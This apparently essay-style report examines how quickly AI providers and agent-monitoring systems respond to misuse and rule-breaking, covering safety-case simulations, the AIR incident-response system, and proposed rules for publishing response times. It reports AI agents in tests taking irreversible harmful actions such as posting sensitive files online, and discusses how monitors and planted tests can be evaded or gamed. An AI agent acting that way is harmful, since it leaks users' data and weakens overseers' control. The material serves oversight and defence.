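Help with biological weapons is the clearest case for prevention. A provider can ban a user five minutes after its model explains a dangerous step, but the user still has the explanation. *Rapid Response* (2024) studies how to patch a model's defences after seeing a few examples of a new attack. It says quick patches suit misuse in which each failure does little harm, but may not be enough when a single answer can do a great deal.

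A response interval can still matter if making the weapon takes much longer than getting the answers. The relevant interval then applies to all the model's users at once, and runs from the discovery that a safeguard no longer works until the provider repairs it or restricts access to the model.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous weakness within one month. To test whether a month is short enough, the researchers simulate amateurs who start trying to cause large-scale harm at different times. Each attempt takes more than two weeks, and the chance of success grows with the time invested.

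At some point in the simulation, all the model's safeguards suddenly stop working. The risk doesn't jump immediately, because the amateurs still have weeks or months of work left. In the example, the risk takes three months to pass the level the developer has promised to stay below, so a one-month repair would leave two months to spare.

The three months come from example inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call their one month arbitrary, so neither number is an estimate for a real model. A developer could copy the method of working out how long the harm takes and setting the limit well below that. The researchers say a month would be too slow if broken safeguards let a user do large-scale harm within days, and they leave threats that fast as an open problem.

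The month also starts only when the developer identifies the danger. If outsiders share a weakness for two months before the developer finds out, a one-month repair leaves no margin. The safety case therefore includes continued testing for weaknesses after release and cash rewards for outsiders who report them. It also recommends practising the repair in advance. A provider could publish the repair time and its best estimate of how long the weakness existed before the company knew about it.

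The same safety case suggests a way to measure how long account bans delay misuse. The developer tells testers who are trying to get dangerous answers when it would have banned them, without banning them, and adds to their recorded time the hours a banned user would need to get a new account. A second group of testers estimates those hours. However quickly a ban comes, it delays the user by only ten minutes if a new account takes ten minutes to get, but by a month if identity checks make it take that long. A provider that wants to prevent harm might do better to improve those checks than to shorten its response time by another hour.

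### Stopping an AI agent within seconds

When an AI agent breaks its instructions, the company running it can build the response into the agent's software. *AIR* does this with written rules, each describing a kind of incident and how to clean up after it. The researchers gave risky tasks to three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot, and one used a web browser. The table gives average times in seconds, and its last column comes from adding up the results for each type of incident.

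| Agent | Time spent on the task | Check | Response | Eradication | Incidents detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 | 96% |
| Household robot | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 | 100% |
| Web browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 | 94% |

The three intervals relate to harm in different ways. The system checks each step after the agent has finished it, and the agent waits for the result before taking another. A longer check therefore slows the work without letting the agent do anything worse. (The delay is considerable. On safe tasks, the checks made the robot and browser agents 40% to 44% slower.)

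Response time can matter more, because a program that the agent has already started may keep running until the system shuts it down. But for many incidents there was nothing left to contain, and in 18 of the 25 categories of risky coding task, the system couldn't reverse what the agent had done. It detected all 25 cases in which the agent posted sensitive files online, but it couldn't take them back.

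In those cases, the useful interval is eradication time, because a new rule can still prevent a repeat. The system's new rules would have prevented a repeat in all 25 cases. If a company runs a thousand copies of an agent, the other 999 could make the same mistake during the 49 seconds before the rule is ready. Requiring agents to get approval before any irreversible step would be safer still.

These results are for incidents that somebody had foreseen, because the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the lists of risks in their test sets. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, detection fell to 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent. The system raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but its false alarm rate could still be around 3%, which would interrupt a busy agent many times a day.

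OpenAI took more than five hours to stop its agents after the alert on 19 July. A built-in response might have taken seconds if someone had written a rule covering the agents' behaviour and nobody had switched it off for the test.

### Rules for publishing response times

Outsiders could interpret a provider's published response times only if the provider started the clock at the first signal in its logs, even if that signal was too weak to justify a ban. Otherwise, the provider could hide a four-day queue by starting the clock when a reviewer confirms the misuse. A case that staff close and later reopen should keep its original start time.

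An early signal can make a good provider look slow. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors often flag preparatory steps, before the user reaches the harmful part. Suppose a monitor flags a user at 9 am and the provider closes the account at 6 pm, two hours before the user would have started an attack. The provider's signal-to-action time is nine hours, but it has prevented all of the harm.

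For this reason, after each serious case the provider should also use the account's history to estimate when the harm began. Like total ischaemic time, the time from onset to action tracks the harm more closely. The provider should list separately any cases it stopped before the harm began.

A response-time measure should count every case and show those with an excusable delay on a separate line. If it leaves them out, readers can't check whether the excuse is being used more often, as happened in American hospitals.

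The provider also needs to report unresolved cases, or the average will omit them. It can list each one as taking "longer than" the time it has been open.

Providers should report response times separately for each level of severity, because spam bans would otherwise obscure the cases that matter most. They should also report a high percentile beside the median, because slow cases persist in this kind of work. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, followed 286,000 phishing addresses after their discovery and found a median lifespan of five and a half hours but a mean of 54 hours. A provider with only a handful of the most serious cases could list all their times.

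Return rates would show whether bans last. Around 3% of the phishing addresses in that study worked again after appearing to be offline. The comparable figure for AI accounts could be much higher, since a banned user needs only a new account to return. The provider will miss some of the people who return, so its figure is a minimum.

The provider should publish wrongful bans as a balancing measure, to show whether acting faster leads to more of them. Counting successful appeals isn't enough, because few banned users appeal. A better method is to have a second reviewer judge a random sample of bans without knowing the first decision.

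Outside auditors should then recalculate everything from the original logs. Companies' published totals can be wrong even when a second record exists. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared platforms' own transparency reports with the EU's database of their decisions, and several platforms had reported fewer actions on notices from users than the database contained. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh in importance among the field's priorities. (Three of the authors work for a company that sells such audits, which they disclose.)

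Finally, somebody has to test what the provider fails to notice. Outside testers could open accounts without telling the provider and behave like fraudsters or hackers, using harmless stand-ins for real targets. As in a planned exercise, they would know when each test began, so they could measure the true onset-to-action time. They could also count the tests the provider never detected.

Put together, the report for one quarter could look like this. All the numbers are invented.

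| | Most serious cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened | 40 | 12,000 |
| Account restricted | 30 | 9,000 |
| No violation found | 4 | 2,900 |
| Still open | 6 | 100 |
| Signal to action, median | 7 hours | 2 minutes |
| Signal to action, 90th percentile | Not reached | 31 hours |
| Onset to action, estimated median | 11 days | 5 hours |
| Known to have returned within 30 days | 9 of 30 | 2,250 of 9,000 |
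| Wrongful bans on second review | 1 of 30 | 14 of 300 sampled |
| Planted tests detected | 14 of 20 | 47 of 50 |

If this provider had reported a single median for all its cases, it would have been about two minutes. The full table shows that its worst problem is taking 11 days to stop serious misuse, and nearly all of that time passes before the first signal. The 90th percentile for serious cases is "not reached" because more than a tenth of those accounts are still open.

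The planted tests also let the provider estimate roughly how much misuse it missed, which it could not do without them. If real offenders are as easy to detect as the testers, and the six open cases turn out to be misuse, the provider detected 36 of about 51 serious cases and missed about 15. With only 20 tests, though, the number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to more than 40.

### Objections to the rules

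Estimating onset would cost money because it takes an investigator's time, whereas software already records the signal and action times. A provider could estimate onset for every serious case and for a random sample of the rest. With 200 sampled cases, the sample's median would almost certainly fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the cases it was drawn from, which is accurate enough to tell a median of hours from one of weeks. Smaller companies could publish once a year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of AI developers' openness, already asks developers to disclose how they enforce their usage policies and to give statistics, so questions about timing would be a modest addition.

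Privacy is a more serious objection. To find the onset, someone has to read a user's older chats, and the provider has to keep them long enough for that. The rules can limit the reading by allowing it only after a reviewer has confirmed serious misuse. Auditors can check most of the times from case numbers and timestamps without seeing what anyone wrote.

The second problem has no complete solution. A provider that deletes chats after 30 days can't tell when misuse began if it started before that, and it would be wrong to make the provider keep everyone's conversations for years to improve a statistic. It should report such cases as "at least 30 days" and accept the loss of precision.

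A quarterly response time for a broad category of misuse tells people who repeatedly lose accounts little, because they already have a fair idea of how long the accounts last. Some security staff will object that published times tell criminals how long they have, and the objection has some merit, especially for rare and dangerous kinds of misuse. Providers shouldn't publish which detector raised each signal or which planted tests it missed. They could give the figures for biological weapons only to a regulator and the auditors.

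The hardest objection to answer is that the first rule rewards a provider for recording fewer signals. If the provider logs only strong signals, the measured interval starts later and its signal-to-action time falls, and an auditor can't find the weak signals that were never recorded.

The other rules make ignoring early signals less attractive. Doing so doesn't shorten the onset-to-action time, and will probably lengthen it, because staff start work later. It should also reduce the number of planted tests that the provider detects. A provider that switched off a detector might therefore report a better signal-to-action time but worse results on the other two measures. Auditors could also ask for a record of every change to the detectors, to check whether response times suddenly improved on the day a detector stopped sending signals.

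This defence depends on the tests being hard to recognise. If the provider learns which accounts belong to the testers, it can respond to those within minutes and to all others slowly. The testers would also have to keep changing their methods, or the provider will become very good at catching old tests. Even good testers can imitate only the kinds of misuse they have thought of.
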